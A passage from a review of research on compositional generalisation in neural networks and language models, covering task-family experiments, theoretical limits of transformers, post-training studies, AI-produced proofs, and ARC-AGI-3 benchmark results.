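Redhardt and colleagues define a compositional task family as a set of tasks that each combine up to K of M modules. Choosing three modules gives 560 combinations when M is 16 and 4,960 when M is 32. The definition also requires that different combinations produce different tasks, and that the length of the shortest program that combines the modules grow more slowly than exponentially with K. The second condition excludes families where every combination follows its own rule, as in a language made up entirely of idioms.

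In their main task family, each module is a matrix of weights. To make a task, a program multiplies each chosen matrix by a strength between 0.5 and 1, adds the results, and uses the sum as the hidden layer of a small network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 16 outputs:

output = Ω · ReLU(z₁Θ₁x + z₂Θ₂x + …)

Here x is the input, each Θ is a module's matrix, and each z is that module's strength. ReLU turns negative values into zero, and Ω is a final set of weights that all tasks share.

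Even with one input and one hidden unit, the output of such a task isn't always the sum of its modules' separate outputs. Suppose module A contributes 2 and module B contributes −3. A alone gives 2, B alone gives 0, and together they give 0, because 2 − 3 is negative and negative totals give 0. A learner that added up one output per module, as in the tile example, would answer 2.

### Plain networks at scale

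The learner was usually a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 1,024 units each. It received the input x and a description of the task. Redhardt and colleagues scored its answers on held-out tasks with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions only as accurate as always guessing the average answer.

Results on new tasks improved as the number of training tasks grew. The number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. With enough data, larger networks also did better, even though they can memorise more. Transformers needed fewer training tasks than fully connected networks.

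The table shows the results for 16 modules taken up to three at a time, with six ways of describing a task. The last two columns, also R² values, show how well a linear formula could recover the strengths of the modules, first from the description and then from the network's third hidden layer. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than guessing the average.

| Description of the task | New tasks | Strengths from description | Strengths from hidden layer |
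|---|---|---|---|
| List of strengths | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| List after a fixed rotation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Instruction in words | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| List scrambled by an invertible network | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| List with intervals of values shuffled | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Examples of inputs and outputs | 0.97 | −0.23 | 0.90 |

A linear formula can't recover the modules from the last three descriptions, but the networks did. Networks that did badly on new tasks had lost the information about the modules in their deeper layers, even when the description was the plain list of strengths. Giving a network a list of parts therefore doesn't guarantee that it will keep them separate.

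Redhardt and colleagues repeated the experiments in a small grid world, where an agent had to act on new combinations of preferences. With 16 preferences combined up to three at a time, accuracy was between 82% and 92% for the five descriptions they could test. The main result is therefore less likely to depend on one peculiar task generator.

### A compact solution exists

Memorising every combination would require a network that grows as fast as the number of tasks. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a much smaller network can do all the tasks in their main family. The difficult part is multiplication, because the network has to multiply its inputs by weights that change with the task. It can do this using the identity

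xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

For 0.6 and 0.3, this gives (0.81 − 0.09)/4 = 0.18. A ReLU network can approximate the curve of a square with straight segments. With n equal segments between 0 and 1, the error is at most 1/(4n²), so ten times as many segments reduce the error a hundredfold. Adding up the modules takes a number of units proportional to M. In total, a network with a largest error of ε needs a number of units of order

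1/√ε + M

when the sizes of the input and of the task's hidden layer are fixed. Going from 16 to 32 modules multiplies the number of three-module tasks by almost nine, but it at most about doubles the number of units.

The theorem shows only that a compact solution exists. Redhardt and colleagues leave open under what conditions training is guaranteed to find it. They cite evidence that training often favours simple solutions. This would explain their experimental results, because the compact solution becomes simpler relative to memorisation as the family grows.

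### Which combinations the training data must contain

Even an ideal learner can't recover a module that never appears in training. Seeing every module isn't enough either if the modules fall into groups that never mix. Take four modules and the six pairs they form:

| Training set | AB | AC | AD | BC | BD | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every module seen, all connected | seen | | | seen | | seen |
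| Two separate groups | seen | | | | | seen |
| Module D never seen | seen | seen | | seen | | |

In the second row, two different sets of modules can produce identical training data. Suppose there are two hidden units, the output is the sum of their values after ReLU, and all strengths are 1. For a given input, A contributes 3 to the first unit and nothing to the second, written (3, 0). B contributes (0, 1), C contributes (−2, 0) and D contributes (1, 1). Swapping the two units for C and D only changes C to (0, −2) and leaves D the same.

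| Pair | Output before the swap | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 4 | 4 |
| CD | 1 | 1 |
| AC | 1 | 3 |
| BC | 1 | 0 |

A learner that sees only AB and CD can't tell which version is right, whatever its architecture and however many examples it gets. Adding BC to the training data, as in the first row of the grid, would reveal the difference.

Redhardt and colleagues tested both conditions with 16 modules combined up to three at a time, and results on new tasks got worse when either was violated. Having a few modules appear much more often than the rest did no harm. But when some modules appeared in only about one training task each, results dropped noticeably, even though every module was present and connected to the others. Their explanation is that a network can memorise a module it meets only a few times as an exception. Pruthi and colleagues' measurements on chains of functions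 also showed that how often a part appears in each position matters, as well as whether it appears there at all.

### More images or more combinations

Uselis and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about scale. They tested image recognition using pairs of attributes with three values each. When models were trained on six of the nine possible combinations, they report that accuracy fell by 27 to 95% on the missing ones, though in each dataset accuracy on at least one attribute fell by only 3 to 17%. With only three of the nine combinations in training, accuracy still fell by 60 to 80% even with four times as many images.

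These results make the networks look somewhat better than they are, because the experimenters used the test combinations to choose the best point in training. Replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer didn't help.

Accuracy on unseen combinations rose with more varied data, both when each value appeared with more other values and when the attributes had more values but the total number of images stayed the same.

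"Scaling data" means different things in the two papers. Redhardt and colleagues added new tasks, which brought new combinations, while Uselis and colleagues added more images of the same combinations. Both sets of experiments therefore support increasing the variety of combinations rather than just the amount of data.

The share of combinations in the training set is also a poor way to compare the two studies. Choosing six of 32 modules gives 906,192 possible tasks, and a random 1% of these still includes each module in about 1,700 different tasks. With two attributes of three values each, training on two thirds of the combinations shows each value with only two values of the other attribute. The image networks also had to infer the attributes from pixels, whereas most of the task descriptions in the other study clearly identified the modules.

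### Why additive codes need so few examples

Uselis and colleagues found a link between success on new combinations and the form of a network's internal code. They compared three ranges of coverage:

- With under 10% of the combinations in training, the codes didn't reliably distinguish even the individual values, and accuracy on new combinations was no better than chance.
- With 25–75%, a simple classifier could read every value from the codes if it trained on all the combinations, but the networks' own accuracy on new combinations was only 60–80%.
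- With over 75%, the codes came close to being a sum of one part per attribute, and accuracy exceeded 90% on most datasets.

A classifier can thus fail on new combinations even though the code contains all the information it needs. In the middle range, the boundary between squares and circles may differ between red and blue objects. If the code is a sum, the difference between square and circle is the same for every colour.

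This is the basis of their proof that two combinations per value can be enough. Suppose a network trains on red squares, red circles, blue circles, blue triangles, green triangles and green squares. If its code is additive, then

blue square = red square + blue circle − red circle

because the contributions of red and circle cancel out. The other missing combinations follow in the same way, since the six seen combinations form a closed chain in which neighbours share a value. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 combinations determine the codes of the other 80.

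The proof also requires that the parts be as independent as possible, so that no colour's contribution looks like a mixture of shapes and other colours. For n values per attribute, the parts must span 2n − 1 dimensions, so a code for ten colours and ten shapes needs at least 19. More importantly, the proof assumes an additive code, which the experiments produced only when most of the combinations were in the training data.

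### Codes in large pretrained models

Models trained on huge collections of images might already have additive codes. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images without labels. They estimated each value's contribution to the code from two combinations, then used the estimates to classify unseen combinations. CLIP did best on colours, while a later version of DINO did best on shapes and orientations. On every dataset, the best model recognised at least one attribute more than 90% of the time, but no model did so for all attributes. The researchers also trained small classifiers on the models' codes. These classifiers beat networks trained from scratch, but still improved as the training data covered more combinations.

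This leaves open whether a network could generalise with a different kind of code. A follow-up paper, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026), proves that it could not under standard training and three formal requirements. The code must be a sum of one part per attribute, with the parts for different attributes at right angles. CLIP, DINO and a similar model called SigLIP have this structure only partly, and those that have more of it tend to do better on unseen combinations.

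Redhardt and colleagues looked for a similar link in four models that generate images from text. They wrote 27 kinds of prompt with interchangeable parts, such as "A panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt". They used a vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to check whether each picture contained the right parts, and tested whether a linear classifier could identify these parts from the generator's internal activity. They avoided layers that receive the text directly, since the parts would be trivially readable there.

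The models also succeeded more often on kinds of prompt with more readable parts. Readability accounted for between 49% and 76% of the variation in success, depending on the model. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments provide. A generator that leaves out the shirt will have less information about a shirt in its late layers, so poor readability may be a sign of failure rather than its cause. Also, nobody knows which of these combinations occurred in the training data.

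### What a fixed representation can learn

The kernel models that Lippl and Stachenfeld analyse keep their internal representation fixed and train only the final weighted sum. For a new pair, they add one value per item, so they can't learn whether two items belong to the same class. For example, they can't infer that A matches C from the facts that A matches B and B matches C, as a person could.

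With three items, the models can do more because they can also use values stored for familiar pairs. Suppose a card indicates whether to go by colour or by shape. Warm colours and angular shapes mean "yes", and cold colours and round shapes mean "no". For a new combination of colour and shape, the model can add a value for the pair of card and colour to a value for the pair of card and shape. If the first value is zero whenever the card indicates shape, and the second is zero whenever it indicates colour, the sum always gives the right answer.

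But training may not find these values. If cold angular objects never occur in training, the learner sees these cases:

| Object | Card says "colour" | Card says "shape" |
|---|---|---|
| Warm angular | yes | yes |
| Warm round | yes | no |
| Cold round | no | no |
| Cold angular (test) | no | yes |

Answering "yes" to every "colour" card and "no" to every "shape" card is a shortcut that is right in two thirds of the training cases and wrong in every test case. The kernel models got either all or none of the test cases right, depending on their representation. Lippl and Stachenfeld also trained convolutional networks and transformers on a version with images, and these networks did worse than chance on the test cases. The networks did better than chance when the training data left out fewer combinations, which made the shortcut less reliable.

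Even on sums, where an additive rule is exactly right, kernel models make a systematic error. Training spreads the explanation over all the available features, so part of each answer ends up in the value stored for the particular pair. A new pair has no such value, and the prediction comes out too small. For training sets that contain every pair with at least one of p chosen items, and item values that average zero, the prediction is the true sum multiplied by

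m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where S is the share of the representation devoted to each single item. It is 0.5 if the representation contains nothing about pairs. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, so the model predicts 4 when the right answer is 6. With p = 3, m rises to about 0.86. Image networks trained to add digits showed the same shrinkage, and it became weaker with more training combinations, as the formula predicts.

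The kernel limits are compatible with the success of Redhardt and colleagues' networks, because those networks changed their representations during training. This is clearest with the scrambled task descriptions, which the networks learned to unscramble. Lippl and Stachenfeld also expect that other ways of learning could overcome the limits. Their theory explains failures best when training changes a network's representation only slightly.

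### Composing functions in a single pass

Other proofs concern what a transformer of a given size can compute, however it is trained. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, consider a prompt that lists everyone's mother, then everyone's profession, and asks for the profession of John's mother. They prove that a single attention layer can't answer such questions reliably when the lists are long enough.

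The proof involves three people. Grace knows the mothers, Faye knows the professions, and Xavier has to name the profession of John's mother. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace tells him that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that he needs Helen's profession, so she has to send the entire list. If there are n people and n possible professions, that takes n log₂ n bits.

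An attention layer works under the same restriction. The position that answers the question gets information from the list of professions only through weighted sums, one for each of the layer's H heads. If each sum consists of d numbers plus a total weight, all stored with p bits, the list can send at most H(d + 1)p bits. The layer must therefore make mistakes when

n log₂ n > H(d + 1)p

With 8 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the right-hand side is 8 × (64 + 1) × 16 = 8,320 bits. A list of 1,000 people needs about 9,970 bits, so the layer will fail on some questions, but the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 5.5%. This minimum rises to 31% for 10,000 people and never exceeds one third.

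A second layer can remove this obstacle, because the first layer can find Helen and the second can look up her profession. For transformers with any fixed number of layers, Peng and colleagues rely on a widely accepted conjecture about computer memory, that L and NL are different classes of problems. If it holds, no such transformer can reliably solve certain problems on long enough prompts, such as deciding whether a series of permitted steps leads from a start to a goal. They warn that these results apply only above some unknown prompt length.

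Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit that doesn't depend on a conjecture. In their task, L functions apply one after another, and each takes the previous result and a new part of the question. To do this, a transformer with L layers needs a size that grows as a power of the prompt length, while with L + 1 layers the size need only grow as a power of the logarithm of that length. The proof relies on the mask that hides later words, and without that mask about log L layers are enough. The limit also disappears if the transformer writes out intermediate results, since even one layer can then do the task step by step.

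This is an important theorem, but it has little force at practical sizes. It excludes transformers with L layers for which

H × d × p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

where n is now the length of the prompt. For two layers and a million words, the right-hand side is 1,000,000^(1/256), or about 1.06. Every transformer that anyone would build exceeds that. The theorem shows that extra layers eventually matter, not that current models are too shallow for any particular task.

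These limits are unlikely to explain why Pruthi and colleagues' direct models scored zero on unseen chains of just two functions, since the same three layers were enough for every chain in training. Theorems about size show which solutions are possible, and Redhardt and colleagues' result shows that one can be quite small, but neither establishes which solution training will produce.

### How long the training examples must be

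Productivity raises a separate mathematical question, because a transformer can learn a rule that works at every training length but fails on longer inputs. Much of the theory uses C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting, for describing tasks a transformer can solve in the same way at every length. If a task has a C-RASP program, an idealised learner that trains on longer and longer inputs eventually finds a solution that works at all lengths. As *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains, this guarantee assumes an endless sequence of transformers trained on increasing lengths. It doesn't show how long the training examples for a single transformer should be.

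Related methods can show which tasks such guarantees don't cover. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) considers an idealised transformer that reads a text of 2N letters. Only an amount of information proportional to log N can pass from the first half of the text to the second. Checking whether the halves are identical requires far more, so such a transformer can't do it at every length.

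*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length for every C-RASP program. Such an algorithm would make it possible to decide whether any two programs always agree by comparing them on all inputs up to that length, which no algorithm can do in general. A sufficient length can be calculated for a restricted version of C-RASP that matches fixed-precision transformers, but this length can grow exponentially with program size. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reduces this to polynomial growth by measuring the training strings in compressed form, so that a thousand repetitions of one letter count as a short string, although the number of examples needed can still be exponential.

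In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) calculate the length and number of examples needed for generalisation together. They prove that if two fixed-precision transformers agree on every string up to a certain length, they agree on all longer strings. This is because such a transformer moves through a limited number of internal stages as it reads and can never return to an earlier one, and strings that are too short don't reach all the stages. For example, a test for at least five alternating blocks of a's and b's gives the same answer as a test for at least six on every string of up to four letters. The shortest strings on which the two tests differ have five letters, such as "ababa".

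Strings just long enough to reveal such a difference may do so very rarely. Suppose that C is 10 and there are two letters, each equally likely at every position. In the worst case, only one in 1,024 random strings of length 10 passes through all the stages, but at least half of the strings of length 20 do. Doubling the length therefore reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of at least 512. Increasing the length further brings little benefit, and adding more examples helps more.

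Henry and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers on three kinds of task, including counting alternating blocks and checking whether every letter of an alphabet had appeared. When tested on strings five times longer than those in training, transformers trained on a few long examples often did better than those trained on many short ones. More complex rules required more and longer training examples, while the size of the network made little difference.

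The theorems apply to an idealised learner that picks random weights until it finds some that fit, and to transformers without position codes. Their constants are too large to give realistic numbers for any actual model. Because the training strings are random, any short combination of letters can occur in them. The results therefore concern longer inputs, and they don't show what happens when the training data systematically leaves out a combination, as in SCAN's "jump" test.

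## What large language models show

In an experiment with SCAN, the researcher knows which commands were left out of the network's training data. Nobody outside the companies that train large language models knows what their training text leaves out, so outsiders can't rule out that a model memorised its correct answer to an apparently new question. A wrong answer may also have a cause other than a failure to recombine. Even so, these models are the largest test so far of whether a network needs built-in relations. As far as outsiders know, they are transformers or similar architectures, with no relational design beyond attention.

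### Recall and other confusions

The first problem is that a language model's training text may include the combinations an experimenter withholds from a dataset, even though they would be new to a network trained only on that dataset. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) call this combination leakage in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*. The older benchmarks SCAN and COGS don't help much, because the training text probably already contains the simplified English they use, as Dhar, Peng and Søgaard note in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026).

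Xu and colleagues' solution is to show the model every case and ask for the rule. In their task, a string of four letters determines a 4 × 4 grid of dots and stars. Each letter has two possible values and controls four of the cells. The model sees all 16 strings with their grids and writes a program that reproduces the grids. A program that lists the cases stores 4 letters and 16 cells for each, or 320 items. A program that treats the letters separately stores one letter and four cells for each of the eight letter values, or 40 items. A program with 40 items scores 100 and one with 320 scores 0, and each wrong grid adds 20 items to the program's count.

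OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from January 2025, scored 96 when each letter controlled a row of the grid, 57 when it controlled a 2 × 2 block, 27 when it controlled a column and 1 when it controlled four random cells. Forty items are enough in all four versions. The model is long out of date, but the pattern suggests that this method doesn't fully avoid the problem either. Programs that fill a grid row by row are common, so familiarity may partly explain the high score for rows. A row is also easier to notice, because its cells are next to each other in the text.

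Raw scores can understate or overstate what a language model understands. Dhar and colleagues asked small language models from 2023 and 2024 whether a sentence with an adjective implies the same sentence without it. For example, a runner who set a new record set a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief. The smallest LLaMA-2 model scored 78 out of 100, and the version trained to follow instructions scored 18. Yet a simple classifier could read the answer from the models' internal states better than chance, so the low score doesn't mean that the information was missing. The 78 is also weak evidence of understanding, because three of the other models scored exactly 78.49, probably by giving the same answer to every question.

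### Multiplication as a graph

*Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, provided the best-known early evidence that language models don't really compose. It represents calculations as graphs in which each node is an intermediate result, with edges to the results that depend on it. Working out 47 × 36 by the school method takes four one-digit products (42, 24, 21 and 12). These combine, with carries, into 282 and 1,410, which add up to 1,692. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine one-digit products, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16.

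GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. Occasional slips would not cause so steep a fall. If the model had followed the school method with a fixed chance of error at each one-digit product, 59% accuracy with nine products would imply about 39% with 16. Dziri and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on a very large number of small multiplications. It did well on new problems of the same size but failed on larger ones. Its correct answers tended to be those whose computation graphs contained pieces that were common in the training data. They concluded that the models match familiar pieces of a calculation instead of learning the general procedure.

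That described those models reasonably well, but it has not held up as a limit on transformers. In 2024, Yuntian Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019, to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy and no written steps. They included the steps in the training examples at first, then gradually removed them. The architecture could therefore compute the whole graph internally, but ordinary training had failed to teach it to do so. Multiplication has also lost most of its value as a test of current models, because they can write out the steps or run a program.

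### What further training adds

After the initial training on text, developers usually train a language model in two more stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and a program rewards successful attempts. Researchers can control the data in these two stages even when they don't know what the original text contained.

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, chose a task that their main model, Qwen3-8B, couldn't do at all beforehand. The model sees three pairs of small coloured grids and has to write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The programs use a special language of 119 functions for operations such as rotating and recolouring grids. A program is correct only if it also works on 22 hidden pairs. The model has to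 write the program without first reasoning in words.

The training data always included 450 one-step programs. When it contained nothing else, the model solved none of the 500 two-step test tasks, even with 64 attempts at each. Adding 250 two-step examples raised the share of tasks solved in at least one of 64 attempts to 33.6%. This measure is generous, because if all the tasks were equally hard, a success rate of about 0.6% per attempt would be enough to reach 33.6%.

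The examples helped only if they needed two steps. Mirroring a grid left to right and then top to bottom is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, so the model can learn that example as a single step. Pruthi and colleagues found the same kind of coincidence in chains of functions. Even a program that needs two steps can appear to need only one when the three grids are badly chosen. For example, if every grid is symmetric, mirroring and then recolouring gives the same results as recolouring alone. The table shows the share of two-step tasks solved in 64 attempts after training on 100 two-step examples of each kind.

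| Training programs | Grids chosen to rule out one-step answers | Ordinary grids |
|---|---|---|
| No single function does the same | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| A single function does the same | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The 18.3% figure excludes one of seven runs, in which training failed; including that run gives 16.4%. Ma and Anand found a similar but weaker effect in ordinary language. After training on 500 questions that could only be answered by combining two passages, a model scored 0.79 out of 1 on new questions of this type, compared with 0.75 after training on questions that were meant to require two passages but could be answered from one. This comparison is rougher because they had to sort the questions by an approximate rule.

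After training on 250 two-step examples, the model solved tasks from 139 of the 427 pairs of functions in the test, which Ma and Anand consider partial but genuine generalisation. The count alone can't establish this, since the training examples could have included all 139 pairs. The model solved 68% of the tasks whose last step stretched a grid horizontally but none of those whose last step cropped it. With the same training, it solved only 2.2% of three-step tasks.

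Reinforcement learning didn't fill these gaps. Ma and Anand mainly used a method that compares a model's attempts at a task and makes the better ones more likely. If all 64 attempts fail, none is better than the rest, so the model learns nothing about how to succeed. When a model had been trained only on one-step programs, its success on two-step tasks stayed at 1% or less after reinforcement learning.

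Reinforcement learning did help a model that had trained on 100 two-step examples. It raised the model's success rate within 64 attempts by 2.1 percentage points, from 20.4%, but the advantage disappeared with 512 attempts. This suggests that reinforcement learning made existing solutions more frequent and added no new ones. For example, if a model has a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt and reinforcement learning doubles this to 2%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rises from 47% to 73%, but in 512 attempts it is above 99% either way. If reinforcement learning had made a previously impossible solution possible, the improvement would remain at 512 attempts. After 250 two-step examples, reinforcement learning had no detectable effect.

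He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, got larger gains from reinforcement learning by choosing different practice tasks. The tasks are operations on data structures such as lists and search trees. A single-skill task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed task might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. They trained models on only one of these two types, with problems of length 5 to 10, and tested them on problems of length up to 30.

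Training on single skills usually improved those skills but did little for composed tasks, while training on composed tasks improved both. The difference was largest for calculations that branch and later merge. Every model was nearly perfect at the single steps, but the accuracy of the model trained only on those steps soon fell almost to zero as the composed tasks got longer. The same asymmetry appeared in a small trial in which a model had to call software tools.

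Accumulating errors explain part of this. If each step independently has a 1% chance of error, a 30-step task fails 26% of the time. How well the single-skill practice covers the situations in composed tasks can matter much more. Suppose that some situation, such as deleting from a list with one item, makes up 1% of the single-skill practice but occurs exactly once in every composed task. A model that fails only in this situation, but always fails there, has a 1% error rate on single skills and fails every composed task. He and colleagues prove that the failure rate on composed tasks is at most the single-skill error rate multiplied by a coverage factor, which in this case is 1/0.01 = 100. Transfer from composed tasks to single skills is easier, because every composed task begins with a single step, and a model that gets the whole task right has usually got that step right.

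Only a correct final answer earned a reward, so the models must have solved some composed tasks from the start. He and colleagues measured accuracy rather than success over hundreds of attempts, so part of the gain may again come from the models more often producing solutions they could already find. The gains were modest on tasks that needed skills missing from the practice, such as handling points in several dimensions.

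A model that never solves a hard problem needs another way to start learning. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) let models produce their own worked examples. The model solves the parts of a hard problem one at a time, a program joins the answers, and the model trains on the joined answer as if it were correct. For example, the model writes one computer command for "output the first five lines" and another for "sort in descending order", and the program connects them into a pipeline.

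In this experiment, Qwen3.5-2B first learned 119 commands separately and then trained on pipelines of two, three and four commands. On new pipelines of two to six commands, it got 88% right when all the commands had also appeared in training pipelines. Accuracy was 73% when one command had been taught only on its own and 46% when all of them had. In SCAN, "jump" was also taught only on its own, and the best early networks scored 1.2% on that test. The comparison favours the language model, though, because its original training text probably included many such pipelines.

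The joining rule can introduce errors even when every part is right. If a program adds 1160 and 2245 in two-digit blocks, it gets 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, and joining these gives 33105 instead of 3405. Errors in the parts also build up. In a test on mazes, a model that solved 99.4% of single rooms averaged 81% on mazes of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that solved 79.9% of single rooms averaged 19%.

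Training on joined answers can prepare a model for reinforcement learning even when some of those answers are wrong. On chains of five string operations, a model trained with reinforcement learning alone never produced a correct answer, so it never earned a reward. After brief training on joined answers, 77% of which were correct, the model improved steadily during reinforcement learning. On Python programs that combined three functions, reinforcement learning alone worked, but a model first trained on joined answers reached about the same accuracy with half the computation.

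Further training can therefore create new combinations when it includes examples that require composition, or when it rewards composed tasks that the model sometimes solves. If the model never succeeds, rewards alone give it nothing to learn from, and if it already succeeds sometimes, they may only make success more frequent. Researchers disagree about how general this last effect is. Others have reported that reinforcement learning teaches models to compose functions they know separately, and Ma and Anand suggest that those models' original training had included similar skills. In all three experiments, the researchers supplied the structure by choosing the examples or deciding how to divide a problem, much as Irie and Lake would recommend. They did not change the architecture to represent relations.

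### Proofs of open conjectures

In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical statements that people had failed to prove for decades. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem for fluids under an outside force, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which is that in any graph where every edge lies on a closed loop, some collection of loops covers each edge exactly twice.

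Nobody had found these proofs before, so the models can't have recalled them whole. Many of the lemmas and techniques were surely in the training text, but combinatorial generalisation means arranging known parts in a new way. Not knowing what was in the training data is therefore a much smaller problem here than in ordinary tests. The proofs are strong evidence against the claim that combinatorial generalisation needs an explicit relational architecture. Attention is itself a relational design, as a defender of the 2018 paper could point out, but nobody had to specify which mathematical objects were related.

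It is less clear how much of this is recombination. In one sense, every formal proof combines known parts, because it starts from fixed axioms and applies fixed rules. In that sense even a brilliant invention is recombination, and the difficulty is finding the right combination among a vast number of useless ones.

A proof is also weak evidence of how often a model succeeds. If one attempt in 10,000 is right and a proof checker rejects the rest, the result is still a valid proof. Companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom list the failures. People and surrounding programs may also have done some of the combining, as in Alpöge's work with Claude. Formalising a known proof, which means writing it so that a computer can check every step, is a better test of sustained accuracy. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model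 did this for Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, but there too a checker lets the model correct its mistakes. None of these results shows how often a model gets the right answer on its first attempt, with nothing to check it against.

### Games with unstated rules

A test can also use new rules, which removes the need to find out what a model has read. The best-known tests of this kind are the ARC-AGI series, which François Chollet devised and the ARC Prize Foundation runs. In ARC-AGI-2, the model has to work out the rule behind a visual puzzle it has never seen. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

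At each step of a game, the model receives a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). It gets no list of objects, so it has to find the entities as well as the relations between them. The score compares the number of actions the model takes on each level with the number people needed when they first played it. A score of 100% means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

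The final tests use hidden games, so models cannot have memorised them, according to ARC Prize (2026). Models may still have been trained on similar material. In results on its earlier puzzles, ARC Prize (2025) found a model using the correct ARC colour for each number in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned colours. That suggests the training data contained many ARC puzzles. Such training would make the type of puzzle familiar, as practice did for Lake and Baroni's network, but it would not supply the rule of a new game.

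Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly. The two columns differ in the harness, the program that passes the game to the model. The standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects. The other also preserves the model's earlier reasoning.

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Best verified model, March 2026 | 0.51% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.78% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
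| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The figures for the last three models come from the ARC Prize results of December 2026, as Faisal reports them. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture but did badly at games that people find easy. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this to lost memory. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels once the program kept its reasoning and condensed it when it grew too long. Sol's low score in that game therefore didn't come from an inability to combine rules.

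The high scores don't seem to come from blind trial and error. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the pieces and plan moves. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbols, calls this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026).

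Marcus has a point, because the model seems to do well by using explicit symbols that stand for objects and rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed for this in 1988, when they accepted that a network could run a symbol system. But as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the model learned to write these symbols without a designer putting them into the network. This is evidence that symbols are useful, but it weakens the case for building them in. Marcus also remarks that outsiders know little about how the system works, so they can't rule out an unpublished relational component.

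Results from an open model make that explanation less necessary. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an attention-based language model that anyone can inspect. His system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards without training on the test games, though much of the performance came from how the program organised the model's work. The annual competition's winning score on the private version of ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026.

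These tests are better evidence of reliability than the proofs, because the score counts every game in the set, including those the model fails. Marcus still considers the robustness of Astra's symbolic models the key open question, and an average over games can't fully resolve it. A model may master a game in which red blocks push blue ones but fail the variant in which blue blocks push red ones. Testing such pairs would come much closer to the question Fodor and Pylyshyn asked about "John saw Mary" and "Mary saw John".

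## Structure supplied by written steps, programs and repeated calls

GPT-6 Astra wrote down symbols to track the pieces of each ARC game, so part of the structure it used was in its text and not in its weights. This suggests a middle position in the dispute about built-in relations. A system may need explicit parts and rules to recombine what it knows, but the network may not have to contain them. Written text, a programming language, or a program that calls the same network many times could supply them.

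### Why it helps to write down intermediate results

A language model writes one token at a time and adds each one to the input for the next, so the text serves as its memory. Each step becomes a small, familiar problem, as it did for the step-by-step models on chains of functions.

Written steps also let a transformer do longer calculations. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of sequential operations before it produces a token. Li, Liu and colleagues prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that T written steps let a transformer of fixed depth solve any problem that a circuit of about T logic gates can solve. This holds even if the numbers inside the transformer have fixed precision and its width grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

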